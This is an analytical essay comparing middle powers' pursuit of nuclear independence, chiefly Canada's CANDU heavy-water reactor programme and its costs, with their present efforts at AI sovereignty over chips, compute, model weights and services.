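# What nuclear history suggests for middle powers seeking sovereignty in AI

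## What do "middle power" and "technology sovereignty" mean for reactors and for AI?

From the 1940s onwards, Canada, Britain, France, Sweden and India built their own nuclear reactors and fuel plants, partly so that no larger country could shut them down. None of the five could match the United States or the Soviet Union. Advanced economies other than the United States and China are now in a comparable position with artificial intelligence (AI), and many of their governments are paying for domestic data centres and models. Political scientists call such countries middle powers, and their goal is usually called technology sovereignty.

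### Middle powers

A middle power is a state with substantial industry and diplomatic influence that cannot match the leading powers. The term comes from Canadian diplomacy. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Middle Power*, the diplomat Humphrey Wrong proposed in 1942 that countries should have the most influence over the matters that concern them most directly. Canadian officials made a similar argument in the negotiations that founded the United Nations (UN), hoping for representation on the Security Council. They did not get it, but the term remained in use.

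*Is anyone a middle power?* (Robertson and Carr, 2023) identifies four ways of defining the term, based on a country's role in international bodies, its economic or military size, how cooperatively it behaves, or whether its government claims the title. The paper proposes dropping the concept. Canada and Australia usually rank between 8th and 15th of 195 countries, well above the middle, and almost nobody calls Russia, Brazil or Iran middle powers even though they rank nearby.

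Their main complaint is that the label no longer helps explain how a country behaves. That complaint does not apply to the narrower question of what a country can build, which is closer to the term's meaning in AI policy. Chatham House, a London policy institute, uses the term for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still want to influence its development and governance. By this definition, a country's status depends on the technology and the date. Britain and France took permanent seats on the UN Security Council in 1945 as great powers, but both were well behind the United States in nuclear technology.

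### Three meanings of sovereignty

Technology sovereignty is a country's ability to keep using and directing a technology when a foreign government or company would prefer otherwise. Politicians use the term for at least three aims. One is self-sufficiency, or making everything at home. Another is freedom from coercion, so that nobody can extract concessions by threatening to cut off supply. A third is legal control, which means the country's own courts and regulators have authority over the technology.

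Few definitions of technology sovereignty require self-sufficiency. *Technology sovereignty* (Edler, Blind and colleagues, 2020), a position paper from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, requires only that a state can develop the technologies it deems critical or buy them elsewhere "without one-sided structural dependency". It explicitly rejects autarky. A later German paper, DLR Projektträger's *Strategically securing technological sovereignty* (2025), sets a stricter standard of guaranteed access at all times and control from research through manufacturing and deployment. That standard looks unreachable for AI, since Chatham House considers full self-sufficiency impossible even for the United States and China.

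In *Davos 2026*, his January address to the World Economic Forum, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney (2026) said that sovereignty would increasingly rest on "the ability to withstand pressure", by which he meant freedom from coercion. A country can have this freedom while importing a great deal, provided it has rival suppliers, a stockpile, or something the supplier needs in return.

Canadian procurement debates mostly use "sovereignty" to mean legal control. In *Canadian AI sovereignty*, a brief for the consultancy Deloitte, Khan and Jancik distinguish "sovereign ownership" from "sovereign requirements". Under sovereign ownership, Canadian-owned firms build and run a system entirely inside Canada. Under sovereign requirements, a foreign firm may supply the system if it meets Canadian rules and only Canadian authorities can access the data. They would reserve sovereign ownership for cases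 such as national security.

A country can achieve some of these three aims without achieving all of them. Suppose it owns a power reactor, licenses it under its own law and staffs it with its own citizens, but buys all its enriched fuel from one foreign plant. It has legal control, but the supplier can still shut the reactor down by withholding fuel. If the country stores ten years of fuel, it is safe from that threat for ten years, even though it makes no fuel itself. The definition of technology sovereignty given above is closest to freedom from coercion, though "directing" a technology also requires some legal control.

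### The nuclear fuel cycle

Physics determined whether a country needed that foreign plant. Uranium as mined, called natural uranium, is about 0.7% uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. These are isotopes, atoms of the same element with slightly different masses. When a slow neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits, giving off heat and two or three more neutrons. A reactor keeps running if, on average, one of those neutrons splits another nucleus. But the new neutrons come out fast, and uranium-238 captures many of them as they slow down. *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text on Canada's power reactors, concludes that no pile of natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction by itself, however large it is.

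Engineers avoid this problem by spacing the fuel out in a moderator, a light material that slows the neutrons while they are away from the uranium. Ordinary water slows them in about 20 collisions, heavy water in 36 and graphite in 115. But ordinary water also absorbs neutrons about 660 times as readily as heavy water does. According to Canadian Nuclear FAQ's *CANDU Nuclear Power Technology*, heavy water is some eight times worse than ordinary water at slowing neutrons, but its ratio of slowing to absorption, which engineers use to judge a moderator, is about 80 times higher.

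A reactor moderated by ordinary water needs enriched fuel, usually with 3.5 to 5% uranium-235, while one moderated by heavy water can run on natural uranium. Graphite also works with natural uranium, but only as metal, not as the oxide that most reactors use. Canada, which with Kazakhstan and Australia mines about two-thirds of the world's uranium according to World Nuclear News' *A guide*, chose heavy water for its CANDU design. Heavy water contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron that makes up only about 150 of every million hydrogen atoms in ordinary water. A country that used heavy water to avoid enrichment therefore needed either a plant to produce it or a friendly country to sell it.

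Enrichment is difficult because isotopes of one element behave alike chemically, so a plant has to exploit their small difference in mass. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium compound to pull the heavier molecules away from the lighter ones. Each machine achieves very little, so operators connect many of them in a cascade. The same machines can make reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, bomb material, which is typically at least 90% uranium-235. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, estimates that reaching 20% takes about 90% of the effort of reaching weapons grade. Most of the effort comes early because making reactor fuel already removes most of the unwanted uranium-238. One kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in roughly 140 kilograms of natural uranium, 25 kilograms of 4% fuel, 5 kilograms at 20%, or 1.1 kilograms at 90%. Ferguson estimates in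 *Proliferation Risks of Nuclear Power Programs* that an operator could reconnect some cascades to make weapons material in a few days to a few weeks, or could run the fuel through the same cascade four or five times.

A country without enrichment can still produce weapons material, because reactors make plutonium. A uranium-238 nucleus that captures a neutron becomes uranium-239, which decays through neptunium into plutonium-239 within days. Plutonium-239 splits as readily as uranium-235. CANDU fuel goes into the reactor with 0.7% uranium-235 and no plutonium, and comes out with about 0.2% of each.

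Reprocessing recovers that plutonium. Operators chop up the used fuel, dissolve it in hot nitric acid and extract the uranium and plutonium with a solvent. The radiation requires heavy shielding and remote handling, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) says reprocessing is easier than enrichment, because plutonium and uranium are different elements and ordinary chemistry can separate them. The plutonium can then go into new reactor fuel or into a bomb.

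How much ordinary power stations matter here is disputed. Operators of a CANDU reactor replace six to ten fuel bundles a day, each weighing about 20 kilograms. At 0.2% plutonium-239, the used fuel removed in about three to five weeks would contain the eight kilograms that inspectors assume for a first weapon. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation does not regard power stations as a major threat, on the ground that their used fuel is only about 1% fissile plutonium and a bomb's worth would take very long to accumulate, but CANDU reactors accumulate it quickly. A country would still need a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium, and would have to get past the inspectors. The mix of plutonium isotopes from a power station is also less suitable for weapons, although the Union of Concerned Scientists considers every mix usable. Heavy-water and graphite reactors are among those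 best suited to making plutonium-239, so a country that chose heavy water to avoid depending on foreign enrichment also got a good source of plutonium.

### Atoms for Peace, the IAEA and the NPT

Atoms for Peace was the American policy of sharing civil nuclear technology, named after President Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953) to the UN General Assembly. According to the US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993), Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear nations hand over weapons-grade uranium and other materials to a new agency, which would distribute them for peaceful work. The United States later supplied other countries with research reactors, fuel and training.

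The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous body within the UN system, was founded in 1957 with two conflicting tasks under its statute. It had to spread the benefits of atomic energy and ensure that its help was not used for military purposes. The second task led to safeguards, which the IAEA describes as technical measures to verify independently that nobody misuses nuclear facilities or diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses. Inspectors compare a state's accounts of its material with what they find on site, and use seals and cameras between visits. Safeguards can detect a diversion but not physically prevent one, and Ferguson points out that a government could expel the inspectors.

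The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five states with nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member renounces such weapons and accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material (full-scope safeguards). In return, Article IV affirms a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The article neither mentions nor prohibits enrichment and reprocessing, and Japan, Brazil and Argentina have pursued one or both under inspection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and have put only some of their facilities under safeguards.

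### The layers of AI

AI depends on a chain of inputs too, and a foreign government can interfere at several points along it. Chips, the specialised processors on which developers train and run models, are at the bottom of the chain. The American company Nvidia is the central supplier, so American export law still applies to its chips abroad. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that Japan's Noetra project, a national effort to build models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors and will therefore stay exposed to American jurisdiction. American firms, in turn, cannot easily do without the wafers, high-bandwidth memory and machines for printing circuits onto chips that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply.

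Data centres house the chips and provide power and cooling, and the industry calls chips and data centres together "compute". Brookings expects five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. A data centre in a middle power is subject to local law, but if an American company owns it, that company is also subject to American law.

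Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model. American and Chinese developers produce most of the important models. South Korea's science ministry counts 59 notable American models in 2025, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models to themselves. Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and these are not far behind the frontier.

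Most users never hold a model's weights. They send requests over the internet to a company's machines, and the company can cut off their access, either by its own choice or because its government orders it to. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

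Buying AI as a service resembles importing electricity more than owning a reactor, and a cut-off takes effect at once. Cut-offs at the other layers act more slowly. A CANDU reactor can run for about six months on its first load of fuel before it needs fresh fuel nearly every day. Similarly, chips already delivered stay useful under an embargo until they wear out or fall behind newer ones, and nobody can recall weights that a country has downloaded. A government worried mainly about coercion therefore has more to fear, at least in the short run, from losing a service than from losing next year's chips.

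### Nuclear history in AI research

Scholars already draw on nuclear history to think about AI, though mostly with countries other than middle powers in mind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that use a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI, and sorts them into four problem areas.

The first group of works covers the early years of a transformative technology and most often cites the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and one lesson for AI is that rivals will not accept a scheme that locks in one country's lead. The second group, on international security, borrows from deterrence theory and treats advanced chips somewhat as arms controllers treat fissile material. A third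 group asks whether AI needs international institutions, often taking the IAEA as a model, and most of these works stress that software is much harder to monitor than uranium. The remaining works look to nuclear power for domestic safety rules, including liability law and incident reporting.

Hatz accepts that the two technologies differ a great deal. AI has uses across the whole economy, private firms lead its development, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. She still finds the analogy useful because it supplies concepts, shows what will not work and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In her view, we also learn something when we find that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is true, but by that standard almost any comparison is useful. Middle powers need to know which precedents carry over. If heavy water freed Canada from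 foreign enrichment, for example, they need to know whether anything in AI would serve the same purpose.

The review contains almost nothing about middle powers. It has no category for them and never uses the term. The closest it comes is a warning that controls run by a "club" of technologically advanced states could deepen global stratification, a criticism that others have made of the nuclear order. Some of the 43 works may well discuss such countries in passing, but middle powers had evidently not become a subject of their own by August 2025. This gap is also unfortunate methodologically. Hatz repeats the caution that nuclear history is a sample of one, a problem that is hard to avoid when studying the superpowers' arms race. But the middle powers ran several programmes under the same physics and made different choices, so their results can at least be compared.

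## How did Canada build its own reactor, and what did independence cost?

Canada's nuclear programme began as a British wartime project. In February 1942 British officials asked Prime Minister Mackenzie King to take in the Cambridge laboratory working towards an atomic bomb, so that German bombers could not reach it. *Atomic Middle Power* (Khazaeli, 2018), a thesis on Canadian nuclear exports, gives two further reasons for the request. Canada had a uranium mine in the Northwest Territories and the only uranium refinery in North America, and the British hoped that a Canadian site would calm American worries about the European refugees on their team. King left the decision to his munitions minister, C.D. Howe, who agreed that August.

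Howe wanted to help win the war, but he was also thinking about what would follow. C.J. Mackenzie, then head of Canada's National Research Council, later said the deciding factors were the peacetime promise of atomic energy and the chance to train Canadian scientists in the field.

### The Montreal laboratory and Chalk River

The first scientists reached Canada in December 1942 and set up in Montreal. *A Short History of the CANDU Nuclear Power System* (Brooks, 1993) describes how they chose heavy water as their reactor's moderator by elimination. The Americans were already building with graphite, so a second graphite project would have duplicated their work. Beryllium was toxic and little more than a laboratory curiosity. Heavy water was scarce, but it slowed neutrons with the least waste, and the British project already had some. Two physicists, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, had carried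 the world's entire stock, less than 200 kilograms, out of France in 1940.

In 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, restricted allied access to its sites because he feared espionage. That August Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which pooled British and American work on nuclear weapons and restored cooperation. King hosted the meeting but did not sign. Joanne Archibald's *What a Cold War Nuclear Reactor Can Teach us* (QOSHE, 2026) argues that the American cut-off accelerated Canadian innovation because the Montreal team continued alone with heavy water and natural uranium. This is only partly convincing, because the British, American and Canadian leaders chose the heavy-water project together, and officials did not pick a site for the reactor until August 1944, a year after the agreement. The United States also sponsored the plant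 at Trail, British Columbia, that produced heavy water.

The laboratory was at Chalk River, on the Ottawa River about 200 kilometres north-west of Ottawa. A small test reactor there, ZEEP, achieved a chain reaction on 5 September 1945, the first outside the United States. The much larger NRX followed in July 1947. By then the British and French scientists were going home to start their own programmes, leaving the laboratory to Canada.

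Canada also came to want control of its own uranium. During the war Howe had secretly bought out Eldorado, the company that owned the mine and refinery, and one British delegate had the impression that Howe would not mind if Britain and the United States had most of the control. By the end of 1945 attitudes had changed. Lester Pearson, then a diplomat, complained that as "a junior third party" Canada might be dragged in directions it did not want to go. When Howe concluded that Britain wanted control of the mine and its output, he wrote that "Canada cannot agree to this."

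In 1952 part of NRX's core failed in a serious accident. About 150 American naval personnel, including the future president Jimmy Carter, came to help shut the reactor down. The US Atomic Energy Commission later asked President Eisenhower for money to help rebuild it, because the US Navy used NRX to test submarine fuel. A third reactor, NRU, started up in 1957. It was designed in Canada and built almost entirely from Canadian components. Its operators could change fuel without shutting it down, which according to Brooks nobody had done before.

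### A design shaped by what Canada lacked

In 1952 the federal government created Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, to run Chalk River and develop nuclear technology. The next year AECL made electricity its main goal. It partnered with Ontario Hydro, the provincial utility, which was running out of rivers to dam and would otherwise have had to burn more imported American coal. Early in 1954 a study group led by Harold Smith of Ontario Hydro started work at Chalk River. Most of its engineers came from utilities and manufacturers.

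Canada had plenty of uranium but no means of enriching it. American enrichment methods were secret, there was no ordinary commercial market for enriched fuel, and what Canadian officials knew suggested that developing the technology for civilian use alone would be prohibitively expensive. Brooks (2001) points out in *CANDU Origins and Evolution* that the United States did not face that expense, because its military had already paid for the enrichment plants. The US Navy had also paid to develop the light-water reactor for submarines, so American manufacturers could adapt it for power stations with relatively little money of their own. Canada chose natural uranium and heavy water because it had experience with both.

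The second constraint was Canadian heavy industry. To drive a turbine efficiently, a reactor's coolant must reach about 300°C, and water stays liquid at that temperature only under roughly 100 times atmospheric pressure. The group's first design put the fuel, moderator and coolant together inside one thick steel vessel. Canadian factories could not make this vessel even for a small demonstration reactor, so AECL ordered it from Britain. A commercial reactor would have needed a vessel about 15 feet across and weighing several hundred tons, with forgings around ten inches thick. Brooks noted in 1993 that Canada still could not have made one.

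The engineers solved this by pressurising only the coolant. In a CANDU reactor the fuel sits inside several hundred narrow tubes, and hot heavy water flows through them at high pressure. The tubes pass through a large tank that holds a separate supply of heavy water, the moderator, which stays cool and at low pressure. The tank can therefore be fairly light, and a manufacturer can make the tubes one at a time. But the tubes stand between the fuel and the moderator, so neutrons have to cross the tube walls once to reach the moderator, where they slow down, and again to return to the fuel. Natural uranium provides few neutrons to spare, and ordinary steel would absorb too many of them. The design became practical once American contractors learned to make strong pressure tubes from an alloy of zirconium, a metal that absorbs very few neutrons.

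Operators refuel CANDU reactors almost daily because natural uranium has little surplus uranium-235 to burn before the chain reaction begins to fail. A light-water reactor can run on enriched fuel for a year or more, then shut down while operators replace a large part of the fuel at once. With natural uranium, these shutdowns would come far too often, so CANDU reactors refuel at full power. The tubes make this possible because each is in effect a small pressure vessel of its own, according to Canadian Nuclear FAQ. Two machines clamp onto opposite ends of one tube, and one pushes in fresh fuel bundles while the other catches the spent ones.

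Pushing fuel through from end to end is simplest if the tubes lie flat, so the designers turned the core on its side. Foster and Brooks (2001), in *CANDU Origins and Evolution*, recall that American engineers at the Hanford plutonium works doubted that a reactor could be refuelled while it was running. But a few Canadian engineers who had never designed a refuelling machine produced a workable preliminary version in five months.

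Parts of the design came about almost by accident. John Foster, one of the lead engineers, did a rough calculation suggesting that fuel bundles could be an eighth of the length of a tube, or about 50 centimetres. W.B. Lewis, Chalk River's scientific head, jumped up at a meeting to say he had reached the same figure. Foster's calculation later turned out to rest on the wrong basis, and Lewis could not remember how he had got his, but by then the length was standard. French engineers had independently chosen a similar length and were reassured to see that the Canadians had too.

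### From demonstration plant to Pickering

The federal cabinet approved the demonstration reactor, NPD, in March 1955. Canadian General Electric, an affiliate of the American company General Electric, won the contract partly because it offered to contribute its own money. Ontario Hydro agreed to build the conventional half of the plant. In March 1957, with the pressure vessel already on order from Britain, AECL's board decided to start again with a pressure-tube design. The change delayed the project and raised its cost, but it allowed Canada to test the type of reactor it intended to build. NPD started up in April 1962 and supplied 20 megawatts to the Ontario grid.

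In June 1959, the cabinet approved the 200-megawatt Douglas Point station without waiting for results from its predecessor, a reactor one-tenth the size. Douglas Point delivered its first power in January 1967. It leaked heavy water from valves and flanges, and radioactive corrosion products built up inside its pipes. AECL, the federal company that owned the plant, carried most of the risk because it sold the electricity to Ontario Hydro at a price based on what coal power would have cost the utility.

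Neither plant was big enough to compete with coal. For Pickering, on the edge of Toronto, AECL and Ontario Hydro designed 500-megawatt units, the same size as those at the utility's new coal station. Ontario Hydro paid what two coal units would have cost. The federal government paid 54% of the remainder and the province 46%, and both were to recover their money from any savings in operating costs. This split isolates the premium for choosing a Canadian reactor over an ordinary power station, at least when construction began, and shows that the utility was unwilling to pay it.

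Ontario Hydro soon changed its mind and ordered another two units entirely at its own expense before the first two were complete. All four came into operation between 1971 and 1973. The utility then built four more at Pickering, eight at Bruce on Lake Huron and four at Darlington, east of Toronto. Quebec and New Brunswick built one each, bringing the total to 22 commercial reactors by 1993.

### What still came from the United States

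CANDU freed Canada from foreign enrichment, but the programme still depended on American technology. The zirconium tubes came out of American weapons and research projects. The metal cladding around the fuel was an American invention that Canada received under a cooperation agreement. American work also led the designers to switch the fuel from uranium metal to uranium dioxide in October 1955, after the US Navy's samples had performed well in NRX. Uranium dioxide holds its shape better and corrodes much more slowly if the cladding breaks.

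Heavy water was a more serious dependency, because a reactor cannot start without a full load of it. Trail stopped selling it in 1956, so Douglas Point's designers had to buy it from the US Atomic Energy Commission. They changed the way the plant controlled its coolant pressure, which Foster attributed mainly to the high cost of heavy water. Depending on foreign heavy water was similar to depending on foreign enriched uranium, since making either requires separating isotopes, but it was milder. A power station loads most of its heavy water once and then replaces what leaks, whereas it needs new fuel for as long as it runs. An American embargo could have delayed the next Canadian reactor but would not have quickly stopped the existing ones.

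The programme also relied on American customers. According to Archibald, nearly all the uranium Canada mined went to the United States under an agreement that lasted until 1960. Khazaeli puts the revenue from uranium at $300 million by 1959. Howe and W.J. Bennett, AECL's president, proposed spending income from American sales on a power reactor, partly to justify AECL's continued existence. From the outset, the government also expected NRU to make plutonium that the United States would buy for military use.

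The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Canada's historical role in developing nuclear weapons* (2012) records that between 1959 and 1964 Chalk River shipped used fuel containing about 252 kilograms of plutonium to South Carolina, where the Americans extracted the plutonium and mixed it into the stocks for their weapons programme. That is enough for about thirty weapons, at the eight kilograms that inspectors assume for a first weapon. Canada restricted all its nuclear exports to peaceful uses in 1965. By then the American military needed much less uranium, and several Canadian mining towns had already lost their main customer.

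### Why Canada built no bomb

Canada could have used this plutonium itself. It had uranium, a reactor well suited to producing plutonium, experienced scientists and, until 1954, a laboratory at Chalk River that extracted plutonium from NRX fuel. But on 5 December 1945 Howe told the House of Commons that Canada did not intend to make atomic bombs, and Prime Minister Louis St-Laurent said much the same in 1949.

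Historians usually cite American protection, cost or Canadian values to explain why Canada did not build nuclear weapons. Khazaeli finds all three unconvincing, because she can find no record that the government ever seriously debated whether to build them. She argues that cost would not have stopped a country with the world's sixth-highest income per person in 1950, since much poorer countries later built weapons. Values are a weak explanation because the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons and Canada's reputation as a peacekeeper both came later. A government with strong moral objections would also probably not have sold plutonium to the American weapons programme.

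Khazaeli's own explanation is that Canadian leaders were used to being junior partners and did not think of their country as a potential great power. King also avoided foreign commitments that might divide the country. The British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, by contrast, wanted a bomb with a Union Jack on it "whatever it costs". Khazaeli's argument about ambition is persuasive, but she dismisses American protection too quickly as an explanation. Ministers who assumed that the United States would defend North America would have seen nothing to debate, so the lack of discussion in the records fits that explanation just as well. Some officials did consider the bomb's effect on security. Marcel Cadieux, a diplomat, argued that a Canadian bomb would make the country less safe by inviting Soviet retaliation.

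The Wilson Center's *Canada Has a Nuclear History, Too, Eh?* stresses that Canadians relied on nuclear weapons for their security and prepared to fight a nuclear war if necessary. From 1963 to 1984, Canadian forces had American warheads, which they could fire only with American consent.

Canada's decision not to build nuclear weapons also affected the price of its electricity. The United States, Britain and France built their first enrichment plants or plutonium reactors for their armed forces, and their civilian programmes benefited from the investment. Canada sold plutonium and had some American test contracts, but it had no weapons budget of its own, so civilian budgets had to pay for most of its later nuclear development.

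### The bill

The largest cost was federal funding for AECL. The Campaign for Nuclear Phaseout, a Canadian anti-nuclear coalition, estimated in 2003 that these subsidies had totaled roughly C$17 billion over fifty years, adjusted for inflation. That total includes basic research and medical work, so it overstates what CANDU alone cost the federal government. It leaves out what Ontario's electricity customers paid for the power stations.

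Heavy water was the most conspicuous failure. Ottawa wanted a domestic supply, and both levels of government wanted jobs on Cape Breton Island in Nova Scotia, where the coal industry was declining. A company backed by the province built a plant at Glace Bay that used seawater. Corrosion ruined much of the equipment before the plant had produced any heavy water, and AECL had to rebuild it, finishing in 1976. Canadian General Electric built a second plant nearby at Port Hawkesbury, which worked better, and AECL later bought it. By then reactor orders were falling and Canada had more heavy water than it could use. Both plants closed in 1985. A third, in Ontario, supplied the industry until the 1990s, so Canada eventually became independent in heavy water, but it paid for much more capacity than it needed.

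Exports were supposed to spread these costs over more reactors. Canada sold 12 CANDU power reactors to six countries: four to South Korea, two each to India, Romania and China, and one each to Pakistan and Argentina. It had also given India a research reactor, which later supplied the plutonium for India's first nuclear test. Canadian General Electric sold the Pakistani reactor but could not find another buyer, and it left the reactor market in the late 1960s. AECL took over, so the federal government was now developing the reactor, selling it and often helping to finance the sale. Romania has finished two of the five units it had under construction in 1993.

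Twelve sales in half a century were too few to sustain a reactor company. In 2011 the federal government sold AECL's commercial reactor business to SNC-Lavalin, a Montreal engineering firm, for C$15 million and a share of future royalties. The price was low partly because the government kept the most valuable asset, the intellectual property. AECL still owns the CANDU design, and the buyer, now called AtkinsRéalis, holds an exclusive licence to it. The government also kept Chalk River and remained responsible for the cost of cleaning up old nuclear sites.

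Supporters point to the reactors' benefits. Chris Keefer, a doctor who co-founded a pro-nuclear group, argues in Maclean's (*How Canada Can Become a Nuclear Superpower*) that nuclear power enabled Ontario to close its coal stations, which he says prevented thousands of early deaths. He also reports that the recent reactor refurbishments at Bruce and Darlington have all come in on budget and ahead of schedule. According to Natural Resources Canada (2026), CANDU reactors generate about 13% of Canada's electricity, and the nuclear sector supports around 90,000 jobs, directly and indirectly, at more than 250 companies.

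Medical isotopes, the radioactive materials that hospitals use for scans and cancer treatment, are another large benefit. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Chalk River Laboratories* states that NRU produced more than half the world's supply, along with 80% of its cobalt-60. Other countries depended on Canada for these isotopes, and hospitals abroad ran short when NRU shut down for 15 months in 2009. But NRU was a research reactor that Canada could have run without developing CANDU. Canada also earned less from isotopes than its output suggests, because foreign companies did much of the profitable processing. NRU closed permanently in 2018 without a replacement of similar size.

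These benefits are hard to weigh against the subsidies because imported reactors would also have provided most of them. A light-water station at Pickering would have replaced the same coal and employed many of the same construction workers. CANDU's additional benefits included Canadian manufacturing and design jobs, export sales, and fuel that didn't depend on foreign enrichment plants. The value of secure fuel depends on how likely a cut-off would have been, and neither side's figures include that value. Several countries sold enriched fuel from the 1970s onwards, so the danger was probably smaller than it had looked in 1954. But Canada had already paid for most of CANDU's development by the 1970s.

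### The 2026 nuclear strategy

The argument for CANDU has since revived, mostly because of strained relations with the United States. On 22 June 2026 the federal government published a national nuclear strategy, the country's first according to World Nuclear News' *Canada aims to grow nuclear and uranium capacity, at home and abroad* (2026). The strategy calls for up to ten new large reactors in Canada, with two under construction by 2035, and for a modernised CANDU design by 2030. The government also wants to sell CANDU reactors in at least four new countries by 2040 and to double uranium exports between 2024 and 2035.

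Officials said the plan could cost more than C$100 billion, and Murray (2026) reported in *Canada looks to build up to 10 new nuclear reactors* that the strategy did not explain how Canada would pay for it. Natural Resources Canada promises a draft financing policy by April 2027. Like the Pickering agreement, the policy will probably have to settle who pays the premium and who gets the savings.

Canada has also lost some of its old independence. Keefer writes that almost every component of a CANDU is still made in Canada, but no Canadian plant has produced heavy water since the 1990s, and the government now has to find a new source before it can build many more reactors. It could restart production at home or turn to an ally.

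Ottawa cannot insist on CANDU, because the provinces choose their own generating technology. Ontario is building a small reactor at Darlington to an American-Japanese design, the BWRX-300, which needs enriched fuel from the United States or Europe. In its strategy, the federal government tells provinces that choose foreign designs to plan for export restrictions and for losing access to fuel or technical support. It is still considering whether Canada should enrich uranium itself, and says the case for doing so would be stronger if the country built many more non-CANDU reactors.

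## How did other middle powers' independent nuclear programmes fare?

In the 1950s natural uranium was the obvious fuel for any country that could not enrich its own. Britain and France burned it in graphite reactors, while Sweden, like Canada, used heavy water. By the mid-1970s Britain, France and Sweden had stopped ordering natural-uranium reactors. Canada and India kept building them, with India copying the Canadian design. Abandoning natural uranium closed Sweden's route to a bomb, but after the same change France built a much bigger nuclear industry than Canada's.

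### Britain and the McMahon Act

The United States cut off Britain, its closest ally, first. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act. It made giving secret atomic information to any foreign country a crime, with a maximum penalty of death. British scientists had helped to build the American bomb, and Roosevelt had promised Churchill in writing that the collaboration would continue after the war. But the promise was secret, and few members of Congress knew of it when they voted.

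British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb, and Britain tested one off north-west Australia on 3 October 1952. The McMahon Act had cut off American help, and some of the project's engineers were grateful. Sir Leonard Owen, quoted in the UK Defence Journal, called the Act "probably one of the best things that happened" because it made the British think for themselves. The project also drew on scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and came home knowing much of what Britain needed. A month after the British test, the United States exploded its first hydrogen device, which was several hundred times as powerful, and Britain had to begin work on a second kind of weapon.

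Congress relaxed the law slightly in 1954, and full cooperation returned with the Mutual Defence Agreement of 3 July 1958. Stoddart's *The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement and the 1980 Trident Decision* explains that the agreement and its 1959 amendments allowed Britain and the United States to exchange warhead information and nuclear materials.

American law suggests that Britain gained access to American weapon designs because it had built its own bomb. When Congress amended the McMahon Act in 1958, it let the president share designs only with an ally that had already made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons. Britain was the only ally that met this condition, so without its 1952 test it would have remained shut out.

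The timing points to other causes. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957, and Americans began to worry that they were falling behind. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan flew to Washington that month, and Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test came on 8 November, about two weeks after the promise. The historian John Baylis writes that Eisenhower had also long thought the McMahon Act a mistake, and that significant numbers of American scientists, defence officials and politicians agreed and worked with British colleagues to get rid of it.

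France tested its own bomb in February 1960 but received no similar agreement from the United States. A weapons programme therefore made an ally eligible for American help, but Washington chose to help the eligible ally it trusted.

The United States also seems to have given Britain less access when British capability weakened. According to a memo cited in *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024), the United States "withdrew support from all but basic technology matters" between 1963 and 1971, when Britain had halted weapons testing. The article nevertheless concludes that politics now sustains the cooperation more than technical merit does, citing the decision to extend the 1958 agreement indefinitely.

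Britain gained this access but came to depend on the United States for missiles. It cancelled its own long-range missile in 1960 and planned to rely on Skybolt, an American missile for its bombers, until Washington cancelled that too. In December 1962 Macmillan persuaded President Kennedy to sell him Polaris submarine missiles instead. According to an American record of their talks (National Security Archive, 1962), Macmillan assured Kennedy that other allies saw the Anglo-American relationship as "a kind of founder company". British submarines have carried American missiles ever since. A British prime minister can order their launch without American permission, but Britain would struggle to maintain the missiles for long if the United States stopped helping.

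### Sweden and the price of enriched uranium

Sweden had the same shortage of enriched fuel as Canada, and it also wanted the option of a bomb. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) traces the programme to the weeks after Hiroshima, when military leaders asked the new defence research agency, FOA, to study atomic weapons. In 1947 the government created a company, AB Atomenergi, to develop nuclear power. Two years later FOA and the company agreed that Atomenergi would build reactors and a reprocessing plant that could supply weapons-grade plutonium if parliament ever voted for a bomb. FOA planned for 100 tactical weapons, and by 1955 it had concluded that Sweden could build them once it had the plutonium.

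Heavy water suited this plan because it let Sweden use its own large deposits of low-grade uranium, which American export controls could not restrict. The heavy water was harder to get, because Norway made it but could not guarantee enough, and Sweden never built the plant it had planned at Ljungaverk in the north. The reactors were small and slow to arrive. An experimental reactor came in 1954, and the Ågesta reactor started supplying heat and 10 megawatts of electricity to the Stockholm suburbs in 1964, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden*. Its successor at Marviken, designed for 140 megawatts, was mostly complete by 1968 but never ran.

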